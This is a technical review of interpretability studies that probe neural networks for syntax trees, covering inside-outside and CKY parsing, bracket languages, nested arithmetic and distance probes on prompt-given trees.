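They first chose a transformer's weights by hand to show that it could run the algorithm. Each position stores the inside probabilities of the spans that end there, and each layer adds the spans one token longer. For `- x ²`, position 2 starts with 0.8 for Base and 0.4 for Size. In the first layer, position 2 reads from position 1 and stores 0.4 for Negative, while position 3 reads from position 2 and stores 0.8 for Power. In the second layer, position 3 collects 0.48 from position 1 and 0.16 from position 2, and stores their sum as the value for S. The remaining layers compute the outside probabilities, starting with the longest spans.

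For a grammar with $N$ non-terminals and sentences of up to $L$ words, this takes $2L-1$ layers, $N$ attention heads per layer and $2NL+1$-dimensional hidden states. The grammar taken from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 non-terminals. For a sentence of 25 words, the network would need 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,001 dimensions, while BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions.

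To shrink the network, Zhao and colleagues kept only the most common non-terminals, 20 for phrases and 45 for single words, and compressed the 20 into 15 combinations. This version needs 15 heads and, for a 25-word sentence, 1,275 dimensions. It parses the Penn Treebank with an F1 of 71.33, compared with 78.77 for the exact algorithm and less than 40 for right-branching trees. All scores from this study are averages over sentences and ignore labels. The network still needs 51 layers, over four times as many as BERT, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce this number. Their attention replaces the usual softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, because the weights themselves represent the probabilities.

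### Probing for trees

The second half of the study looked at what trained networks learn. Earlier work had found that probes on English models parsed much worse when the sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so the probes may have relied partly on meaning. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on 10 million sentences generated from the Penn Treebank grammar. These sentences follow English syntax but have no coherent meaning.

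For each word, the probe predicted whether the word shares a deeper or shallower constituent with the next word than with the previous one, and by how many levels. These differences are enough to rebuild the tree. The probe's input was the word's hidden state concatenated with that of the end-of-sentence marker. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe and a neural probe with a single layer of 16 hidden units, each on 10,000 sentences. The table gives the neural probe's F1 for the model with 12 layers and 12 heads in three settings: trained and tested on generated sentences, trained and tested on real sentences from the Penn Treebank, and trained on generated sentences but tested on real ones.

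| Input to the probe | Generated | Real | Trained on generated, tested on real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding of the word | 39.06 | 39.31 | 33.33 |
| Input embeddings of the word and its two neighbours | 62.67 | 63.91 | 57.02 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 73.71 | 71.32 | 66.99 |
| No probe: exact algorithm with the true grammar | 81.61 | 78.77 | 78.77 |

(For the last entry, the published table repeats 81.61. Because the test sentences are the same real ones as in the middle column, this is probably a slip.)

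The exact algorithm is given every rule and its probability, but it scores only 81.61 on sentences from its own grammar. Much of its error comes from ambiguity, since the tree that generated a sentence is often not its most likely parse. The probe's score of 73.71 on generated sentences is therefore about 90 per cent of the exact algorithm's.

The second row is more useful for judging what the network has learned. The best layer scores almost 35 points higher than the word's own embedding, but joining the embeddings of three adjacent words, without any network, accounts for 24 of those points. The AST-Probe study lacked this baseline, so neighbouring tokens may also account for a good part of its gap between trained and random networks. The remaining 11 points somewhat understate the network's contribution, because giving the probe three adjacent words also improved its score on the trained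 layers. Zhao and colleagues found the result surprising but kept the single embedding as their main baseline, arguing that three joined embeddings already contain context. They also warn that F1 favours short constituents, which make up most of any tree and need little context.

Testing on real sentences lowered the score by about 5 points, so most of what the probe learned from generated text carried over to English. The study tested no other change of data, and this one was mild because the real sentences come from the corpus that supplied the grammar.

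### Probing for span probabilities

To test for the quantities the algorithm computes, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each span length. Each probe took the last layer's hidden states for the first and last word of a span and predicted the product of inside and outside probability for the span's most likely symbol, divided by the largest such product in the sentence. The largest product is always that of the start symbol over the whole sentence, so the target is the probability in the last column of the worked example.

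As a control, they assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of words and trained the same probe to predict it from the first and last word of a span. These are the correlations between predicted and target values on Penn Treebank sentences:

| Span length in words | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, span probability | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe, random numbers | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
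| Neural probe, span probability | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Neural probe, random numbers | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The probes clearly recover some information for short spans. For spans of 10 words, however, the linear probe fits the random numbers better than the real probabilities, and the neural probe's advantage on the real probabilities falls to 0.09. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models contain the span probabilities, but the evidence for this is weak for long spans, where parsing is hardest. In favour of their conclusion, a probe trained on generated sentences performed almost as well on real ones.

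A high correlation also doesn't show that a network encodes the whole distribution over trees. Most spans have a probability close to 0 and a few have one close to 1, so a network that encoded only the likeliest tree, with 1 for each of its constituents and 0 for everything else, would still correlate strongly with the true probabilities. Applied to `- x ²`, it would assign 1 to Power and 0 to Negative, where the correct values are 0.75 and 0.25. Distinguishing it from a network that encodes the distribution would require scoring the probe only on spans whose true probability is well away from both 0 and 1, and the published scores don't separate these spans. When Zhao and colleagues used rank correlation, the neural probe's score for 10-word spans fell from 0.78 to 0.43, which they attribute to the difficulty of ranking the many spans near zero.

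They acknowledge that a model might work quite differently from the inside-outside algorithm and still contain its probabilities. Their results suggest that the trained models do not follow the hand-built construction. The construction handles spans one word longer at each layer, so a 25-word sentence needs 24 layers for the inside probabilities alone. In the trained models, the tree scores levelled off by layer 3 or 4, and a model with only three layers scored 72.62, about a point below the 12-layer model. Attention heads in later layers tended to connect words that were further apart, but heads in the same layer covered many different distances, whereas a head in the construction deals with one span length at a time.

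### Ambiguity and the CKY algorithm

A related experiment trained transformers on the trees directly. The CKY algorithm (named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger) builds up spans as the inside pass does, but keeps only the most probable option instead of adding them all up. It returns only the most probable tree, which for `- x ²` is the left one.

In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) generated random grammars with 20 non-terminals, drew about 200,000 sentences from them, and trained transformers to predict each sentence's CKY tree. They measured ambiguity by the entropy of the trees given the sentence. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, an entropy of $H$ means the same uncertainty as choosing among $e^H$ equally likely trees.

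| Rules in the grammar | Entropy | Equally likely trees | F1, standard transformer | F1, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 98.31 | 99.06 |
| 400 | 3.99 | 54 | 87.86 | 91.07 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 17,000 | 74.80 | 81.78 |

The best variant shares weights across layers and predicts the tree from the gradients of a learned score, which imitates a mathematical property of CKY. Since CKY would score 100 on all three grammars, Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that transformers do not compute anything like it.

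An ambiguous sentence can have several trees of nearly equal probability, so choosing the wrong one can lower F1 a lot even when the mistake is small. The study therefore also reports how much less probable the predicted trees were than the correct ones. On the largest grammar, the standard transformer's trees fell short by 0.45 in log probability per rule, or a factor of about 1.6 for every rule in the tree. Near-ties do not explain a gap that large, though some of it may come from the very low probability that the researchers assigned to invalid rules. They add that a different architecture or loss might do better.

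These networks were trained on the correct trees, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models had to infer the syntax from words alone. If direct training doesn't produce an exact parser for ambiguous grammars, masked-word training probably doesn't either. The networks trained on the least ambiguous grammar came close to exact parsing, which suggests that a high probe score on an unambiguous grammar is weak evidence of how well a network handles several plausible trees.

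### Comparing probabilities outside the training data

A network with a low loss on its training data must predict nearly correct probabilities there, regardless of how it computes them. Comparing its predictions with the correct probabilities on other data is more informative, because two methods that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues made this comparison for trees of a fixed shape. Their sequences have 16 tokens, generated by a binary tree with four levels, using a vocabulary of four symbols. Because the shape is fixed, the inside-outside algorithm reduces to belief propagation, which passes probabilities once up the tree and once down. They trained a transformer to fill in masked symbols, and its probabilities were close to those of belief propagation, both on new sequences from the grammar and on sequences of random symbols.

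They also trained networks to predict the root symbol, using a different grammar for training than for testing. In the training grammar, the symbols at some level of the tree depend directly on the root and not on the levels between, which removes the longer-range patterns from the data. When tested on the original grammar, these networks were as accurate as belief propagation, an exact algorithm, run with the training grammar's rules. An unrelated method would be unlikely to lose accuracy by the same amounts. Each training sequence was labeled with a single root symbol, but the networks' outputs approximated the exact probabilities even where the sequence left the root uncertain.

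These results are strong evidence of which function the networks compute, but weaker evidence of the steps they use. Listing every tree and adding up the probabilities would give the same answers on any input. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 inner nodes, so four symbols can fill it in about a billion (4¹⁵) ways, and a small transformer cannot go through them all. It must reuse intermediate results, but it could do so in many ways.

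To identify the steps, one would have to change an intermediate value and observe the output. Suppose a network stores 0.8 for Power in `- x ²`, and an experimenter changes it to 0.4. If the network uses this value as the algorithm does, the probability of the left tree should fall from 0.75 to 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.16) = 0.6. Zhao and colleagues made no such changes and left reverse-engineering their models to future work.

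### The order in which non-terminals become readable

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked transformers as they trained on a grammar whose trees vary in shape. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at every level. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols with equal probability, so strings have 8 to 27 tokens and the grammar allows 1,872 tree shapes. The network predicts the last token of a string from all the others. Parley tested it only on 27-token strings, in which every symbol expands into three. About one in 8,000 training strings has this shape.

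As in the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, the difficulty is local ambiguity. If a string ends in `a b c`, one three-symbol rule may have produced all three tokens, or a two-symbol rule may have produced `b c`, with `a` ending the previous constituent. After a given `a b`, about two tokens can complete a three-symbol rule and about two can complete a two-symbol rule, so a network that can't distinguish the cases has to spread its prediction over nearly four tokens. Identifying that `a b` and the next token come from one rule narrows this to about two.

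The test loss fell in steps, and Parley could match the loss at each step to the best possible prediction from a certain part of the tree. At one checkpoint in each stage, he fitted linear probes to the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs that serves as a token's hidden state. The probes looked for three non-terminals, each at the last token of its constituent. They became readable in this order:

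| Training step | What the prediction uses | Newly readable non-terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Last three tokens, with two and three confused | – |
| 16,384 | Last three tokens as one constituent | Over tokens 22–24 |
| 262,144 | Last nine tokens | Over tokens 19–21 |
| 2,097,152 | The whole string | Over tokens 1–9 |

The second row shows why a network would learn a non-terminal that does not contain the missing token. Once the network has recognised tokens 22 to 24 as a complete constituent, token 25 must begin a new one, so the last three tokens almost certainly come from a single rule. The earlier checkpoints also serve as a baseline, because the same linear probe could not read the non-terminal over tokens 1 to 9 until late in training, so the probe did not learn the grammar by itself. Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw a similar order with their fixed trees, where the networks' predictions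 first matched belief propagation on short-range patterns and accounted for the higher levels later.

Parley found this information in different layers depending on whether the tree shape varied. In a three-layer transformer trained only on strings from the tree in which every parent has three children, a probe after the first layer could predict the last token as well as the rules of the lowest level allow, and each further layer added one level. In transformers with 6 and 12 layers trained on varying shapes, the probe could read the highest non-terminal, the one over tokens 1 to 9, only from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass, which builds up constituents, and the second half as the outside pass, which uses them to correct the prediction.

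This fits the algorithm's order, but Parley, like Allen-Zhu and Li, probed only for the true non-terminals, not for the false candidates that an inside pass would also store. Inside-outside needs a fixed number of steps for a given grammar, but the boundary lay near layer 3 in the 6-layer network and near layer 6 in the 12-layer one. Training seems to spread the computation over all the available layers. Parley chose a grammar in which the complete string nearly always has one tree shape, so his experiment examines how a network resolves ambiguity but leaves open whether it can represent ambiguity that remains in the complete string, as in `- x ²`.

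Three layers were enough for the fixed shape, but on varying shapes three-layer transformers did not reach the best possible loss, even with wider hidden states and about 10 million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum for this grammar. Six-layer models trained more reliably, and 12 layers brought no further gain.

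## Balanced brackets and nested arithmetic

Balanced brackets take much less memory to parse than ambiguous strings, which require a network to keep several candidate constituents for the same tokens. A parser can find the tree for balanced brackets in a single pass from left to right, storing only which brackets are still open. Researchers can therefore write down in advance what the hidden states should contain and fit a probe for it.

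### Stacks and counters

A Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced strings over one or more types of bracket. Dyck-1 has one type, and these rules generate it, with ε for the empty string:

```
S → ε | ( S ) | S S
```

Dyck-2 adds a second bracket type and the rule `S → [ S ]`. It contains `[()]` but not `([)]`. These grammars are ambiguous, because `()()()` can split after the first pair or the second. But every tree for a given string pairs the same brackets, so the nesting is unambiguous.

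The standard way to check a string uses a stack, a list that changes only at its end. For each opening bracket, the parser adds an entry. For each closing bracket, it checks that the last entry has the same type and then removes it. The string is balanced if no check fails and the stack ends up empty. The nesting depth at a token is the number of entries on the stack, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Here is the trace for `( [ ] ( ( ) ) )`:

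| Token | Stack after the token | Depth | Round brackets open | Square brackets open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `(` | `( (` | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `(` | `( ( (` | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| `)` | `( (` | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `)` | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `)` | empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The depth at each token determines the tree, because an opening bracket's partner is the first later token where the depth falls below the level that the opening bracket raised it to. For example, if the first `(` raises the depth to 1 and the depth next falls below 1 at the last token, those two brackets are a pair. A probe that gets every depth right therefore recovers the whole tree, but a single wrong depth can pair brackets wrongly.

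In Dyck-1 all stack entries are the same, so the parser only needs to count them. Counting is not enough for Dyck-2, even with a separate counter for each bracket type. On the invalid string `([)]`, both counters rise to 1 and return to 0 without going negative, just as they do on the valid string `([])`. The strings that pass both counters form a larger language called Shuffle-2, in which a balanced string of round brackets and a balanced string of square brackets interleave in any order. Shuffle-k extends this to k bracket types.

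### Probing for the counter

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained small transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Each transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 32-dimensional embeddings, and each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network had to predict which tokens may come next. In Dyck-1, `(` is always possible and `)` is possible whenever the depth is above 0. The network therefore has to keep some kind of count to know whether any bracket is still open, though it never has to output the depth.

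The probes took the layer's output at one token and predicted the depth as one of several classes. They ranged from a linear classifier to a network with six layers of 128 units, and each bracket type in a Shuffle language had its own probe. The data were 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens from the transformer's training corpus, with 8,000 for fitting the probes and 2,000 for testing them. Tiwari and colleagues describe the accuracy as high even for the linear probes. When they replaced the depths with random values as a control, accuracy fell to about chance.

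If they drew each random value independently, this control has the same weakness as Silva and colleagues' shuffled labels, on which a probe of any size would score at chance. An untrained baseline would be more informative, but the study has none. Attention in an untrained network probably spreads over all the earlier tokens, and a plain average of their embeddings already contains the shares of opening and closing brackets. The difference between these shares is the depth divided by the number of tokens so far, and the embeddings include the position. An untrained network might therefore give the probe much of the information it needs.

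Accuracy was higher on the Shuffle languages than on Dyck-1, and it rose with the number of bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each depth changes less often when there are more types, on average once every six tokens in Shuffle-6. The depths are also easier to guess when there are more types. In a 50-token Shuffle-6 string, each type has about eight tokens, so its depth is nearly always small and often 0, whereas the depth in Dyck-1 can reach 25.

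The title's "stack representations" also claim more than the probes can show. In all four languages, a stack would contain identical entries and the probes look only for its length, so they cannot tell a stack from a counter. A test for a stack would need Dyck-2 and a probe for the type of the last open bracket. (Tiwari and colleagues also believed that they were the first to use probing classifiers on models trained on formal languages, but Allen-Zhu and Li had probed transformers trained on context-free grammars two years before.)

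### A network with a known program

The study's best idea is a positive control. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and Tracr is a compiler that turns a RASP program into a transformer's weights, without any training. Tiwari and colleagues compiled a program for Dyck-1 and fitted their probes to the resulting network. The program labels each prefix of the string as balanced (T), as legal but still open (P) or as illegal (F):

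```
( ( ) )    gives   P P P T
( ) ) (    gives   P T F F
```

One way to compute these labels is to subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones at each position, then check whether the result has ever been negative. The probes recovered the depth from the compiled network, whether they predicted it as a class or as a number.

A compiled network tests a probe more strictly than an untrained baseline does. A probe can score higher on a trained network than on a random one for several reasons, but researchers know which quantities a compiled network computes and in which layer, so they can check the probe's answer. If the probe misses a count that the compiled network is known to compute, a low score on a trained network is weak evidence that the count is absent there. If the probe finds the count in a layer before the compiled network computes it, the probe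 is computing the count itself.

Tiwari and colleagues ran only the first of these checks and found that their probe can detect a counter where one exists. They could also have compiled a program that never counts, to see whether the probe reports a counter anyway. The check they ran is fairly easy to pass, because a compiler normally gives each variable its own coordinates, while a trained network may spread a count over many directions that also carry other information. They leave to future work whether the trained networks use the depth that the probes recover.

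### Many solutions for one bracket language

A stack is the obvious mechanism for Dyck-2, and a transformer could implement one visibly, with an attention head in which each token attends to the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had reported such attention patterns in trained networks. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether these patterns are typical. Myopic methods examine one part of a network, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix.

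Their theory concerns bounded Dyck languages, which cap the nesting depth, and transformers with two layers. The first layer outputs nothing but the type and depth of each bracket. In the second, the last token collects a contribution from every token in the prefix. Suppose one inserts the same matching pair into the prefix β times. Let $v$ be the sum of the contributions from the original prefix and $w$ the joint contribution of one inserted pair. The network rescales the total before using it, and as β grows,

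$$\frac{v + \beta w}{\lVert v + \beta w \rVert} \;\to\; \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on $v$, which encodes the type of bracket still open, so in a long enough string the network could not predict whether `)` or `]` must come next. The network avoids this only if $w = 0$, so the contributions of two matching brackets must cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, every such network that predicts optimally at all lengths satisfies it, and that a network with a large enough feedforward part can satisfy it and predict optimally.

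Many attention patterns meet the condition, including one in which all tokens get the same weight. To see how that can work, let an opening round bracket at depth 1 contribute the vector $R_1$, a square one at depth 2 the vector $S_2$, and so on, and let each closing bracket contribute the negative of its partner's vector. For the prefix `( [ ( )`, the sum is

$$R_1 + S_2 + R_3 - R_3 = R_1 + S_2$$

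The closed pair cancels out, so the sum contains only the two brackets still open. The feedforward part picks the deeper one, $S_2$, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. The sum encodes the stack, but the attention weights don't single out the `[`. The network needs a special token at the start of the string because `(` and `((` would otherwise have the same average. Wen and colleagues trained networks with uniform attention to more than 99 per cent accuracy.

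Ordinary training did not favour the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head on Dyck-2 strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with a maximum depth of 4. Every network predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, yet the attention patterns changed with the random starting weights. To measure this, they trained each design from 40 random starts and compared the second-layer attention patterns on one prefix, adding up the squared differences between the weights. Zero would mean identical patterns:

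| Networks compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained, no position information | 2.27 |
| Trained, with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained, first layer fixed to output type and depth | 0.24 |

The trained networks' patterns differ from each other almost as much as random patterns do. Fixing the first layer makes them much more similar, but the shared pattern still depends on the learning rate and on how the first layer encodes type and depth, and most of the patterns do not look like a stack.

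A second theorem shows that a single weight matrix does not always identify the function a transformer computes. For any chosen weight matrix in a large random transformer, one can set selected weights to zero in two different ways, producing networks that compute quite different functions but in which that matrix is identical. The theorem only shows that such pairs exist, in networks much larger than the functions require, so the weight matrices of trained networks may still be informative in practice.

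These results weaken the earlier evidence from attention. Wan and colleagues chose the CodeBERT heads that link tokens with the same parent, and Allen-Zhu and Li found strong attention between constituent boundaries. A network can have these attention patterns without relying on them to track syntax, and another network can track syntax just as well without them.

A probe of hidden states differs from an attention map because a hidden state combines the output of all the earlier layers. In the example above, a probe on the sum would find the open brackets whether attention is uniform or follows the stack. A probe is therefore a better test of whether the structure is present, but it reveals little about how the network computed the structure, since several mechanisms would give the same probe result.

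The trained networks had also not learned the exact rule. Their accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length, and networks that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty for any change in a network's output when a balanced string is placed in front of its input. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. A probe fitted and tested on strings of training length would not have revealed the problem.

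### Two ways to evaluate an expression

In nested arithmetic, every bracketed expression has a value, so researchers can test both whether a network tracks the nesting and which steps it takes to compute the result. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) ran such tests in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, before transformers were common and before Hewitt and Manning's probe. Their expressions contain the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets around every operation, as in `( 10 - ( 5 + 3 ) )`. The network reads one token at a time and has to output the result at the end.

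A network could evaluate nested additions and subtractions with either of two strategies. The recursive strategy solves each bracket first. At an opening bracket, it puts the current result and the pending operator on stacks and starts again from 0. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and combines them with the result of the bracket. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It needs no stack of intermediate results, but it has to track whether the next number counts as positive or negative, so it puts the current sign on a stack at each opening bracket and restores it at the closing one.

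Here are both strategies on `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) )`, which equals −1:

| Token | Recursive: current result | Recursive: results set aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | add |
| `5` | 5 | 0 | 5 | add |
| `-` | 5 | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| `(` | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | subtract |
| `(` | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | subtract |
| `2` | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | subtract |
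| `-` | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | add |
| `3` | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | add |
| `)` | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| `+` | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| `7` | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | subtract |
| `)` | −1 | 0 | −1 | subtract |
| `)` | −1 | none | −1 | add |

After the `3`, a network that follows the recursive strategy should contain −1, the value of `2 - 3`, and one that follows the cumulative strategy should contain 6, which is 5 − (2 − 3). To test for each strategy, Hupkes and colleagues computed its value at every token and trained a linear model, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict that value from the hidden state at the same token.

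The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a single hidden state of only 15 numbers, which it updates after each token. They trained 20 GRUs on 15,000 expressions with 1, 2, 4, 5 or 7 numbers. Most also did well on new expressions with up to 9 numbers, and their errors grew slowly with length. On 5,000 expressions with 9 numbers, the classifiers' predictions for the best GRU had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier predicted whether the next number would be added or subtracted, with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy on expressions with up to 5 numbers and 93 per cent on those with 9.

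Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy, and the gap between 0.95 and 0.52 is hard to explain otherwise. The two strategies often give the same value, as they do at 5 of the 13 tokens in the table, so the 0.52 is not evidence of a partly recursive strategy.

However, the fit was poor on right-branching expressions such as `( 5 - ( 2 - ( 3 - 7 ) ) )` and very good on left-branching ones such as `( ( ( 5 - 2 ) - 3 ) - 7 )`. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the strategy predicts the opposite. The network needs a stack only to restore a sign when a number follows a closing bracket, which happens in left-branching expressions but never in right-branching ones.

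A simpler shortcut, ignoring the brackets, may explain part of this. In left-branching expressions, every number takes the sign of the operator just before it, so the shortcut gives the correct running total at every token. On the worked expression, however, it gives 5 − 2 − 3 + 7 = 7, when the answer is −1. The GRU can't rely on the shortcut alone, because it was accurate on expressions of mixed shape. But a network that tracks signs through a few open brackets and loses track of them at greater depth would behave much as this one did. Hupkes and colleagues compared only two hypotheses, so the one that fit better may still be wrong in detail.

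A recursive network trained for comparison receives the tree and combines the vectors in each bracket, working from the innermost bracket outward. It had more trouble with deeper trees whichever way they branched, whereas the GRU had more trouble with right-branching trees.

The GRU's answers depend on the brackets, but it seems never to compute the value of most subexpressions. A tree probe that looked for the value of each inner node would therefore have failed. Hupkes and colleagues found the running total because they had thought of it beforehand and knew its correct value at every token.

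### Nesting depth in the output of recent models

Recent studies of nesting depth have mostly tested whether language models give the right answer. *Unraveling Syntax* (October 2025, revised June 2026) includes a small arithmetic test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant. Five problems were sums of 50 short expressions, each nested at most two deep. Another five were single expressions nested up to seven deep. The model solved all five sums but only two of the deep expressions, although the sums contained more terms.

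The researchers call this anecdotal. If depth made no difference, all three errors would still fall on the deep expressions one time in twelve. The deep expressions also produce harder fractions. In the paper's two examples, the chain comes to 707449/1260 and the deep expression to 892410719/448320600, so long arithmetic could account for some of the errors. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, solved every problem in three to four minutes and may have used a calculator or a program.

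The same paper tests a small transformer trained on nested round brackets with an `a` in the middle. Its prediction error stayed low when the input grew by adding groups like `(a)` side by side, but rose when the input grew by opening more brackets. With 200 open brackets, the error was about 0.16 to 0.17, regardless of the string before them. Predicting the next token here requires no counting, because after one or more opening brackets in a row, the grammar produces another `(` with probability 0.8 and `a` with probability 0.2. The error therefore more likely comes from long runs of `(`, which were very rare in training, than from losing track of the open brackets. Testing that tracking would require measuring how well the network predicts the closing brackets.

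*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much larger test, which converts expression trees into text and back. The researchers generated 2,450 expressions with 2 to 8 operators, nested 2 to 6 deep. One model turns an expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, a second model reconstructs the expression from the word problem alone, and a computer algebra program checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. They ran all pairings of 16 models, with reasoning modes switched off.

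The best pairing, in which GPT-5 wrote the word problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the expressions from them, succeeded on 92.9 per cent of the expressions. The average across the 12 open-weight models was 9.4 per cent. The success rate fell as the expressions grew. It dropped from 88 per cent with three operators to 71 per cent with eight for word problems by the four strongest writers, and from 64 per cent with two operators to 13 per cent with eight for those by open-weight models with at least 8 billion parameters.

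Suau and colleagues attribute a failure to the model that wrote the word problem if none of the 16 models could reconstruct the expression from it. By that rule, at least 73.6 per cent of the failures were due to the writing. The two largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, recovered 51 to 70 per cent of the expressions from the best models' word problems. They recovered 85 to 88 per cent when a program wrote the expressions in bracketed notation instead.

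Accuracy depended on the shape of the tree as well as its size. Suau and colleagues count the operators whose right-hand operand is itself an operation. `a * b + c` has none, and `a + b * c` has one, because the product is the right-hand operand of the sum. Among expressions of equal depth, accuracy fell as this count rose, with an average rank correlation of −0.48. A writer can describe `a * b + c` in the order of calculation ("multiply a by b, then add c"), but for `a + b * c` the writer has to mention `a` and then finish the product before using `a`. The GRU of Hupkes and colleagues also had more trouble with right-branching expressions, although a recurrent network with a 15-number hidden state and a large transformer may struggle for different reasons.

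Tree shape still mattered less than model size. In an analysis of the open-weight models, the sizes of the two models accounted for 57 per cent of what predicted success, while depth, operator count and right-branching together accounted for 21.6 per cent. Training can also remove much of the difficulty. Training on about 3,600 examples with the same operators and tree shapes but different variables and numbers raised the average reconstruction rate for ten open-weight models' word problems from between 0.1 and 27 per cent to between 52 and 60 per cent.

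The equivalence check accepts any expression with the same value, so `(a + b) + c` counts as a match for `a + (b + c)` even though their trees differ. The score therefore measures whether the meaning is preserved, and is more lenient than the constituent F1 that the AST-Probe study used.

Neither the arithmetic test nor the word-problem study looks for an expression's tree in a model's hidden states. A model that fails on a deep expression may have no usable tree, or it may have the correct tree and lose it while calculating or writing. Distinguishing these cases would require stating a tree in the prompt, fitting a distance probe to the hidden states, and then removing the subspace the probe finds to see whether the answers change.

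## Binary trees stated in the prompt: distance probes and ablation

Experiments with H-probes, a method published in May 2026, give the model a small binary tree in the prompt, so they don't test whether it can work out the tree itself. The model has to write the path from one node to another, and the researchers use linear probes to look for the nodes' depths and the distances between them in its hidden states. They then remove the subspace the probes found and check whether the model still gets the path right.

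### The task and the probes

Each tree has a depth of 1 or 2, so it has three nodes or seven. The researchers number the nodes and shuffle the numbers, which gives trees like this one:

```
        5
      /   \
     0     3
    / \   / \
   6   2 4   1
```

To get from 6 to 4, the model should write `6 0 5 3 4`. Half of the 1,000 prompts ask for one path like this. The other half ask for two paths in a row, such as 6 to 2 and then 2 to 5, which gives `6 0 2 0 5`. Because of the shuffling, a node's number is unrelated to its place in the tree, unlike a code token such as `=` or `return`, which is a good clue to its place.

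Three of the models are Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The other three are Qwen 1.5 Chat models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. All six can write up to 2,000 tokens, including their reasoning, before the answer line. The probes use only the hidden states at the node numbers in that line.

For each layer, the researchers first reduce the hidden states to ten principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. In most layers these cover about 90 per cent of the variance. If $z_i$ contains the ten coordinates of token $i$, the distance probe is a matrix $B$ with 2 to 5 rows that predicts

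$$\hat{d}_{ij} = \lVert B(z_i - z_j) \rVert$$

and training minimises the squared error between this and the tree distance. The depth probe is a single direction in the same ten dimensions, fitted by linear regression. As a baseline, the researchers fit the probes to shuffled labels.

The probe here uses ordinary Euclidean distance, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probe squares it. Ordinary distance cannot fit branching trees exactly, but this probably makes little difference in trees of this size. For example, the three neighbours of node 0 above can be placed evenly around it at a distance of about 1.12 instead of 1, which puts them 1.93 apart instead of 2.

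### What the probes recovered

The table gives the results of the best layer for each model, with five rows in $B$.

| Model | Paths fully correct (%) | Distance, mean squared error | Depth, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
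| Chat, 14B | 17.9 | 1.25 | 0.34 |

For the path `6 0 5 3 4`, guessing a distance of 2 for every pair gives an error of 1.0. The comparison is rough because the answers vary in length and the study gives rare distances more weight, but it suggests that the distance probe found clear structure only in the two larger reasoning models. The depth correlations are modest throughout.

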